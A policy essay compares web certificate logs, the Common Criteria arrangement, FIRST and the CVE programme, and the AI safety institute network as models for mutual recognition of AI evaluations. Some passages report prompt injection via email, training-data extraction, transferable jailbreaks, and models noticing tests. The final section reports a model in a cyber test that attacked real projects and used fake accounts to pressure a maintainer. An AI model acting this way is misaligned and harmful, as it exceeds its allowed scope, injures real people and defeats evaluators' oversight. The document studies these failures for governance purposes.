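The most promising arrangement is probably for large buyers to demand a test certificate and for cloud providers to check it. Borrowing from the certificate logs, an evaluator could publish a signed, dated record of each test, along with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Before running a model for customers, the cloud provider would compute the fingerprint and look for a matching record. A website that hosts open-weight models could do the same, although this would not cover copies on private machines. Members would also have to decide how much a developer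 may adjust a model before it needs a new test.

Two differences from the web would remain. First, there are about 200 major certificate issuers but only a handful of frontier developers, so almost every removal would resemble Symantec's, and a business that has built its products around one model cannot replace it in minutes. Second, software can tell almost instantly that a certificate lacks a required field, and anyone can repeat the check, but a cloud provider that finds a valid test record learns only that an evaluator was satisfied, as DigiNotar's auditors had been.

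## The Common Criteria arrangement: one country's security test accepted by others

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of hardware and software, from firewalls to smart cards. Under an arrangement among 36 governments, a manufacturer can have a product tested in one member country and the others accept the result. This is the closest precedent for an alliance in which AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) rely on each other's tests. The arrangement doesn't bar anyone from selling uncertified products, but certificates matter because large buyers ask for them. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations fail, reports that the United States requires a certificate for products on its national security systems.

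### How a laboratory tests a firewall

The manufacturer first writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims and marks which parts the laboratory will examine. For a firewall, the manufacturer might claim that the device supports twelve named encryption methods and rejects forged certificates. The laboratory tests the product only against this document, so a manufacturer can exclude the most popular feature from testing and still get a certificate. A protection profile limits this freedom by setting standard requirements for one type of product, such as network devices.

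The laboratory, usually a private company with a government licence, sets up the firewall following the manufacturer's manual. Evaluators then try one encryption method at a time, and may find that the firewall accepts only nine of the twelve. They send it broken certificates and check that it rejects them for the right reason. They also search public sources for known flaws and try to exploit any that might apply. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The body publishes the security target and a summary report, but keeps the detailed technical report confidential.

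Many countries grade the depth of an evaluation by evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. Common Criteria India, India's certification scheme, explains that a higher level means evaluators verified the security claims more extensively, not necessarily that the product is more secure. The United States has dropped the levels and instead requires every product of a given type to match the same profile exactly.

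*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of all the published certificates, reports that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. A 2020 presentation defending the system, on the website of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put the cost at far less than one euro per unit sold and the delay at about a month beyond normal development. These accounts can both be right, because a fee that is minor for a company selling millions of smart cards may be more than a small firm with one new product can afford.

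### Who issues certificates and who accepts them

The arrangement dates from 1998 and took its present form in 2014. It is not legally binding, and a member may refuse to accept a certificate for a product that will protect classified information. The Common Criteria Portal, the arrangement's website, lists 18 members that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Turkey. Another 18 only accept them, including Britain, Israel, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. China belongs to neither group. The total may have grown since, because the programme for the arrangement's September 2026 conference included ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026).

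A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from existing issuers watch its certification body at work on real products. Issuers then reassess each other about every five years, and one that fails can lose its status.

The arrangement requires only limited trust between members. Under the rules in the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, they recognise levels up to EAL4 if the product follows a profile written by an approved international group, and otherwise only up to EAL2. A chip that a French laboratory has tested to EAL6 may therefore count as EAL2 in Japan. This affects a large share of the market, since 999 of the 1,794 certificates valid in July 2025 claimed EAL3 or higher, going by the figures in the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List*. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common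 Criteria (CC) certificates* describes separate agreements that some European countries have had since 1998, which came to cover higher levels for products such as smart cards. Governments evidently accept basic tests from a wide group but rely on a few partners they know well for demanding ones.

The total, including expired certificates, had reached 6,788 by August 2026, according to the research site sec-certs. A few countries issue most of the certificates. France, the Netherlands and Germany accounted for 53 per cent of the valid certificates in July 2025, and Qatar for one.

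### What a state without laboratories gains and gives up

Cyprus joined in July 2025 as a member that only accepts certificates. Its government can ask for a certified firewall in a tender and rely on evaluators in Germany or Canada. It could have done that without joining, since anyone can look up the certificates, but members also help run the system through its meetings. Members that certify few products can still have influence. India had issued only ten of the certificates valid in July 2025, yet it chairs the arrangement's technical board until 2028, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026).

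In return, an accepting state gives up control over what the laboratory examines and how thoroughly. Its own manufacturers have to go abroad for certificates. It also inherits other countries' mistakes, as Estonia did in 2017. Researchers had found that chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys, so that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. Estonian ID cards, which people use to vote online, contained such a chip with a French certificate. Janovsky and colleagues report that a memo went to all EU members that June, but it named other products. The Estonian government learned of the danger only in early September, shortly before municipal elections, and later suspended the digital functions of about 760,000 cards.

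Some states that accept certificates also want to issue them. Ukraine, which joined in June 2025, is working towards issuing status so that other members will recognise its certificates, according to ICTIP, the institute that houses its certification body. New Zealand, by contrast, gave up its issuing status in 2021. Britain stopped issuing in 2019 because few British buyers or developers wanted certification and its cybersecurity centre thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less important, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Both still accept certificates, so a state can keep most of the benefit without paying for its own scheme.

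### What a certificate misses

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the manufacturer releases a security patch, customers must either install it and stop using the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. *Assurance continuity* rules allow small changes without a full new evaluation, but Patel argues that this process is too slow to keep up with attackers. Manufacturers may hold back improvements because a change breaks the certification, according to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020).

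Janovsky and colleagues measured the problem by matching certified products with the US government's database of software flaws. They left out smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws there. Of the flaws they matched, 59 per cent became public after the product's certification date. The other 41 per cent were already public, which reflects worse on the laboratories. Some of these may be false matches, since the matching software was wrong in about a tenth of its product matches, and others may have concerned parts outside the security target. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), Mariia Bakhtina, who works with the same research group, says buyers wrongly take a certificate to mean that a product has no vulnerabilities.

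Small updates to certified products don't always help either. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 that manufacturers had issued after flaws came to light. One, published three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified.

Critics also say that evaluators spend too much effort on documents and too little on attacks. In evaluations based on a protection profile, the laboratory has to consider only an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Researchers got past one certified PIN-entry device by making a hole in the casing and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Deeper testing does not guarantee security either, since the faulty Infineon chips had passed at high levels. In 2012, Steven Murdoch, Mike Bond and Ross Anderson blamed incentives: the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a thorough laboratory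 risks losing customers to a lenient one. Patel agrees, but his experience comes from one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he does not estimate how often evaluations fail.

There is some evidence that deeper evaluation helps. Janovsky and colleagues found practically no correlation between a product's evaluation level and its number of flaws (−0.02), but flaws in products with higher levels tended to be less severe (−0.28). This second link is modest and may arise partly because manufacturers seek high levels for simpler products.

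### Shared profiles and the European scheme

The 2014 version of the arrangement shifted the emphasis to shared protection profiles. Manufacturers, governments, laboratories and academics write these together, as they did for the network device profile (ND iTC, 2025). Where a country requires products to match a profile exactly, manufacturers can no longer choose the easy requirements, and buyers can compare two firewalls. The tests are also public, so manufacturers can run them in advance. But using a shared profile doesn't mean that products are tested against a stronger attacker, and it doesn't change who pays the laboratory.

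Members have also limited how long certificates last. Since June 2019 the portal has moved them to an archive after five years, and some countries set shorter limits. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists a Juniper network product that the United States certified in June 2026 for two years, and French smart-card software certified the same month for five.

The EU went further and replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the EUCC. The European Commission adopted it in 2024, and the first certificates were issued under it in 2025. Every EU country must recognise them. The holder of a certificate has to watch for new flaws, analyse their effects and report them, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These duties after certification address the worst gap in the older system, at least on paper. According to ENISA, an amendment of December 2025 covers whole series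 of similar products and revises the rules on changes. It is too early to tell whether certified products have become safer. Patel warns that the American and European methods are diverging, which could make certificates less useful internationally.

A cheaper reform, time-limited testing, may suit AI better. France and Germany recognise each other's "fixed-time" certificates under an agreement published by ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. For these, the laboratory gets a set period to find what it can. There is demand for such tests. In 2022 the Spanish laboratory jtsec began 60 evaluations under LINCE, a lighter Spanish scheme, and three under the Common Criteria, according to its *Common Criteria Statistics Report for 2022* (2023).

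### Certifying a model that keeps changing

If a developer updates a model every six weeks and the evaluation takes six months, the certified version is four versions behind by the time the certificate is issued. Patel suggests that certifiers of constantly updated software could approve the development process and test samples, or certify a stable core and let the rest change. He concedes that nobody has a workable version of either. A stable core is hard to identify in a language model, because a small amount of extra training can change behaviour in areas the developer did not intend to change.

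Patel raises a second problem: evaluators can list a firewall's encryption methods and test each one, but they can't list everything a trained model might do. They have to sample, and the result depends on how they write the prompts, which tools they give the model and how long they keep trying. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts. An institute that tries ten times has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰), while one that tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance. Without either making a mistake, the first would probably pass the model and the second would almost certainly fail it.

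A certificate therefore has to state how much testing was done. If all ten attempts fail, the institute can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below 26 per cent. It needs about 300 failures in a row to say that the rate is below 1 per cent. Both figures apply only to the prompts and tools it used. Somebody may find a better method next month, so a certificate should expire even if the developer does not change the model.

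Before one institute could rely on another's test, they would have to settle at least the following:

| Question | Common Criteria | Possible rule for language models |
|---|---|---|
| What did the laboratory test? | A named version and configuration | A fingerprint of the weights, plus the standing instructions, tools and safeguards |
| What counts as a pass? | The requirements in the security target | A maximum success rate on agreed dangerous tasks |
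| How hard must it try? | An assumed attacker's skill, time and equipment | Minimum attempts, staff hours and computing budget, with the safeguards on and off |
| What happens after a change? | A short review or a new evaluation, depending on the change | A short automatic test for every update, and a full one if the scores move too far |
| How long does the result last? | Usually two to five years | A few months |
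| Who checks the tester? | Other issuers, about every five years | Other institutes, every year |

The alliance could check testers more strictly than the Common Criteria arrangement does. Other institutes could give the candidate a model in which they have hidden a dangerous ability and see whether the candidate finds it. AI safety institutes already have some practice in comparing methods from their joint tests. Developers should pay into a common fund, and the alliance should assign the evaluator, so that no developer can choose a lenient one.

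The alliance would also need a register of which products depend on which model. Smart-card makers build certified software on certified chips, and Janovsky and colleagues found more than a hundred certificates that referred to two of the faulty Infineon chips. The Estonian card was not among them, because it used a different chip with the same faulty software library. A flaw in one widely used language model could similarly affect thousands of products.

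Agreeing on the method would still not oblige anyone to act on the result. Each member would have to write into its own law that issuing or withdrawing a recognised certificate has the same effect as if its own institute had done so. The Common Criteria's low ceiling suggests starting with tests that institutes can describe openly, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons rely partly on secret information, and governments will probably share those tests with only a few allies at first. A member should be able to reject a certificate if it has specific evidence against the model, but it should have to give that evidence to the issuing institute, which can then repeat the test.

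## FIRST and the CVE programme: sharing warnings about security flaws

Researchers keep finding flaws in products that laboratories have already tested, and someone has to warn users before criminals exploit the flaws. Two institutions organise much of this work worldwide. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects the specialists who deal with attacks. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning concerns. Neither institution can penalise a company that ignores a warning.

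### How FIRST began and whom it admits

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It disabled perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 machines then on the internet. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up an emergency team, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. William Scherlis, who worked on the plan for the team, told Communications of the ACM that institutions needed somewhere to share information they did not want to make public.

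Other organisations soon formed their own teams, which struggled to work together across languages, time zones and technical conventions. A second worm exposed the problem in October 1989, and the teams founded FIRST the following year, according to FIRST's history. SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST announces 2026 cyber security conference trio* (2026) reports that FIRST had 837 member teams in 115 countries by March 2026. FIRST now advertises more than 900. The teams work for governments, companies and universities.

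A team applying to join FIRST needs two existing members to vouch for it. Under an older, archived version of FIRST's *Guidelines for the Membership Application Process*, one sponsor visits the team and both write letters of recommendation. A committee reviews the application and then sends it to all the members, who can object if they distrust the applicant.

Members mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. Red limits the information to the people in the conversation. Amber lets recipients share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter version of amber allows sharing only with colleagues. Green allows sharing within the security community but not in public, and clear means no restriction. The labels are not legally binding, but a team that leaks a red message can expect others to stop sharing sensitive information with it.

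FIRST does more for smaller states than the CA/Browser Forum does. Cybil Portal's *FIRST Suguru Yamaguchi (SY) Fellowship Program* describes a scheme that brings in up to four teams from developing countries and gives them cheap conference passes and reduced fees for five years. Namibia's national team joined FIRST in December 2025 and takes part in the scheme, according to Observer24's *Namibia represented at global cybersecurity conference*. FIRST's *Annual Report 2025* lists 41 extra training workshops in 29 countries. Two of FIRST's ten board members work for organisations in the Dominican Republic and Uruguay.

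### How a flaw gets a number

MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the CVE programme since 1999 with US government money, which now comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). More than 500 organisations can assign CVE numbers, up from 26, according to FIRST. Most are software companies that number the flaws in their own products. Others cover a country, an industry or a group of open-source projects, and a few handle products that nobody else covers.

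Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image lets an attacker take over a photo program. She reports the flaw privately to the maker, which confirms it, reserves a CVE number and starts work on a patch. The two agree on a publication date. On that day the maker releases the patch, along with a short record of the affected versions and the type of flaw. Security software around the world can then search for those versions on customers' machines. If the maker could fix parts of the problem separately, each part gets its own number.

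This procedure is called coordinated disclosure. A vendor with no deadline may leave a flaw open for years, but immediate publication would help attackers before users could protect themselves. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the vendor, even if no patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the vendor releases a patch in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. The threat of publication is the closest thing the system has to a sanction, and the person who found the flaw can carry it out without permission.

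### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from doing business with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, without a licence. The US government said Huawei's equipment helped China spy, which Huawei denied. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, took legal advice after the department changed its export rules again in August, and suspended Huawei in September.

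FIRST said it regretted the decision and would work with Huawei and the department to resolve the problem, according to Fierce Network's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. In the meantime, Huawei lost access to the groups where members discuss threats and to an automated platform for sharing information about malicious software. TechNode (2019) warned that this could put many of Huawei's users at risk. Those users included phone companies in rural America and in countries that had no part in the dispute.

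A temporary US licence still let people tell Huawei about flaws in existing equipment, as *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019) explains. But Huawei could no longer follow the discussions where members often notice a threat before anyone can write a formal report. The United States later relaxed its rules for bodies that write technical standards, though that work is different from exchanging warnings. ONVIF, an industry forum for security cameras, restored Huawei's participation, according to SEN's *ONVIF Reactivates Dahua, Hikvision, Huawei*.

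China restricts the flow of warnings too. Since September 2021 its rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. They also forbid anyone who finds an unpublished flaw from giving the details to foreigners other than the product's maker. That November, Alibaba's cloud division reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source tool, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months for not promptly telling the ministry.

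An AI warning network with American and Chinese members would have to satisfy both governments. It should get written exemptions from each before the first emergency, and these should cover group discussions and automated feeds as well as individual reports.

### The CVE funding scare

The CVE programme depended on one government for funding. On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice-president Yosry Barsoum warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day, and predicted damage to national databases, security products, emergency response and critical infrastructure. Old records would stay online, but MITRE would add no new ones, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

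CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the contract was worth $57.8 million and the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026.

Barsoum said that CISA had found "incremental funding" to keep the CVE programme going, but Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said there had been no funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". CISA was facing deep budget cuts at the time, so the industry's alarm was reasonable. Even if Hartman was right, a contract problem in one country brought a service that defenders use worldwide within hours of stopping.

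Several board members responded by launching a non-profit CVE Foundation to make the programme more independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). By March 2026, the foundation had not replaced the existing arrangement, and CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) cites sources who say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. That makes another sudden lapse less likely, but the money still comes from a single government.

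Europe has built alternatives to the CVE programme. ENISA opened a European vulnerability database in May 2025, although an EU law had called for one in 2022, well before the scare. The database assigns its own numbers to flaws and lists the CVE numbers beside them. Luxembourg's incident response centre started a decentralised system called GCVE, in which each participating organisation can issue numbers without waiting for a central body. GCVE reserves a prefix for existing CVE numbers to keep the two systems compatible.

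ENISA also took on a coordinating role inside the CVE programme in November 2025, so Europe seems to want a backup more than a separate system. Even a backup carries a risk, because if the systems diverge, one flaw could have several numbers, and a hospital might not realise that two warnings concern the same problem.

### WannaCry and the limits of a warning

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began locking the files on Windows computers and demanding payment in bitcoin. It infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals, which had to cancel appointments and operations. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. Investigators later linked it to North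 Korea.

Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and the health service's IT agency had told hospitals to install it. Many had not, and some had medical equipment they could not easily update. A faster warning would have made little difference to a hospital that had not acted on the first one.

Sharing did help once the attack began. Companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre exchanged findings informally, and that evening a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before it attacked. Earlier sharing might have helped much more. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and reportedly used it for spying for more than five years. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool. Governments in an AI network would face a similar temptation to keep quiet if they found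 a way past the safeguards of a model that a rival state uses.

Wilkinson and colleagues note that WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

Repairs may now be falling further behind. In June 2026 FIRST forecast about 66,000 new CVE numbers for the year, far more than it had expected in February, partly because AI helps people find flaws. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says only about 7 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026 are realistically exploitable, but it considers the capacity to install patches the new bottleneck.

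### Which AI problems have an owner and a patch

Some AI problems already fit this system. In 2025 the company Aim Security found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak confidential data from a user's organisation. The flaw was in how Microsoft had connected a model to people's email. Aim reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer at once with a change on its own servers and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711.

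A flaw inside the model is harder to repair. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, eventually printed passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI could block that request, but the researchers pointed out that the model would still contain the memorised text and that someone might find another way to extract it. It is unclear how many CVE numbers such a problem should get, because thousands of differently worded requests may exploit one weakness and no single fix reliably stops them all.

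Several developers' models may also share a weakness. Andy Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that strings of characters designed to defeat the safeguards of open-weight models often also worked on commercial chatbots. Whoever finds such an attack has to warn several competitors at once, because the first to publish a fix could reveal the attack to everyone else.

A dangerous ability in a language model may have no patch. Suppose evaluators discover that an open-weight model gives usable advice on making a toxin. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A public warning would not help ordinary users, and attackers would learn from it which file to look for. The warning should go in confidence to those who can act on it, such as the websites that host the file, the companies that sell the ingredients, and health and security agencies.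 There may never be a safe date to publish the details. A 90-day deadline for publication makes sense only if someone can use that time to fix the problem.

### Reporting AI incidents today

Volunteers and editors have compiled more than a thousand cases in the AI Incident Database since 2020, mostly from press reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* argues that such trackers "just scratch the surface" and that industry controls much of the data needed to understand AI's effects. Databases built on news stories will usually include cases such as a chatbot giving a customer bad advice, but they will miss a near-accident inside a laboratory unless someone leaks it. A rise in the number of cases may also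 reflect only greater interest from journalists.

The OECD has tried to standardise what people report. Its 2025 reporting framework has 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, human rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. If a model helps a tester plan a poisoning, for example, that is a hazard, because nobody was poisoned. The near misses that a baseline standard should cover are hazards in this sense, and reporting them lets other developers act before anyone gets hurt.

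Private channels carry more technical detail. Since October 2024 MITRE has run a scheme through which companies exchange anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems. Leading developers share some information through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Paris Declaration promises alert systems. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared channel that would pass each report to every affected developer. The shared channel would solve the problem of warning competitors at the same time, but someone would have to run it and keep it secure.

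Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but a 2025 California law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days. An alliance could also require developers that receive a warning to tell the network, within a set time, what they have done or why they can do nothing. WannaCry suggests that this duty to respond matters at least as much as the duty to report.

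Smaller states could join such a network cheaply through the incident response teams they already have. Namibia's team, for example, could pass a confidential warning about a model to local banks and hospitals even if it couldn't test the model itself. FIRST's policy group expects AI to harm organisations with the weakest security most, so these countries have good reason to want the warnings. They would also need money and staff to act on them.

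## The international network of AI safety institutes

A warning network depends on someone finding problems first, and for language models, AI safety institutes do much of that searching. Since November 2024, institutes and similar offices from ten governments have compared their methods in an international network. This network is the closest thing AI has to the Common Criteria arrangement, though its members do not accept each other's results in place of their own.

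### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network opened in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed. At the launch, the members adopted a mission statement, and more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024).

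Thirteen months later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement, which should build trust and so encourage people to use AI. Earlier that year, Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

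The network has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a test, block a release or fine a developer. The EU's AI Office can enforce the AI Act, but that power comes from EU law. The American member does not seem to want the network to gain regulatory power. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the American centre's job as helping industry to develop voluntary standards and states that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

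### Three joint tests

The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to find out whether they could test the same model in the same way.

In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public tests so that they could study the testing procedure. On a set of school mathematics problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

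The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that a model scored 73.3 on a reading test when Britain ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. Debugging could not remove the difference, because none of the three had made a mistake. The Americans had spent longer on their prompts, given stricter instructions and let the model reason before answering, while Britain and Singapore had used basic instructions. The American score was closer to the best the model could do, and the other two were closer to what a casual user would get.

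The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested safeguards in ten languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave the first results in February 2025. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers found an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, although on privacy both models did worse in English than in some other languages. Safeguards failed most often against attempts to bypass them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one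 model responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time.

A third language model also graded the responses, and in Japanese it disagreed with the human reviewers 18.9 per cent of the time. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated grader had passed the response because of the warning. For example, when prompted about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but explained what the test would need. The grader passed this response, but the human reviewer failed it.

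National law also complicated the grading. Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe its copyright made no sense there. In Britain the poem is under copyright until the end of 2035. Institutes that wanted to accept each other's results would have to agree on whose law defines harm, or leave such questions out of the shared test.

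The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. One agent passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks and the other 23 per cent.

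An agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't operate the tools for one, so not every failure in these figures was dangerous behaviour. Poor skills could also make an agent look safer. The Canadian reviewers thought that hidden instructions in Farsi often failed because the agents lacked the skill to carry them out, and expected safety in Farsi to get worse as the models improved. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a 46 per cent pass rate has a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points either way. The two automated graders disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

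Britain led the second strand, on cybersecurity, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the office's part. The testers gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles and up to ten attempts at each, varying one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, which is more reassuring than the reading test, though they tried only two variations of each. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance but not the other's. On about half of the easier set of puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would not have been a reliable measure.

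Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores, which in a test for dangerous abilities would make the models look safer than they are. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or broken connections, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts on the easier set and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts.

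Some members have continued in smaller groups. Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The earlier exercise had shown that agents struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

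- decide what a test is for before running it
- publish enough for others to repeat it
- settle whether they want the model's best performance or its typical performance
- check for errors, even on a small budget
- report each test separately
- write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them
- state the uncertainty and make test conditions realistic
- consider other languages and cultures

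Most of this is ordinary good science, and a developer could follow all of it and still release a dangerous model. The questions members had not settled matter more for a baseline standard: whether a test should rest on a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what to test first when money is short, which findings to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it.

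The network (NAAIMES) published a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It advises them to read the test questions themselves, compare a sample of the automated grades with human ones, and record every change they make to the prompts. It also warns that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. Its section on "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show what it can do, addresses the cause of the disagreement over the reading test.

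The guide does not cover attacks on safeguards, agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, whether a model helps people to do harm, or how to interpret results. A baseline standard would need to cover nearly all of these. The network intends to take up agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and individual members have published papers on some of the open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, argues for openness, with exceptions for material such as data on biological weapons or methods of defeating safeguards. These exceptions make sense, but they will make the most important tests the hardest for outsiders to repeat.

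### Why a test score can't yet justify a fine

Suppose an alliance required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of a dangerous skill. If institutes disagreed as they did over the reading test, the American result would trigger the rule and the British and Singaporean results would not. The published margins of error wouldn't help, because the British and American ones were less than half a point and covered only random variation, not the choice of prompt. A developer facing a fine would hire experts to rerun the test with the prompts that best suited its case. Members could fix the prompts in advance, but then developers could train for them, and a fixed prompt may suit one model better than another.

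Models can also recognise tests. In the third exercise, some agents carried out harmful tasks while remarking that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test, as happened in July 2026. Britain's institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project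 and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent. Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. A regulator would struggle to reward improved results if the two organisations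 with the best view of the evidence cannot agree on what those results mean.

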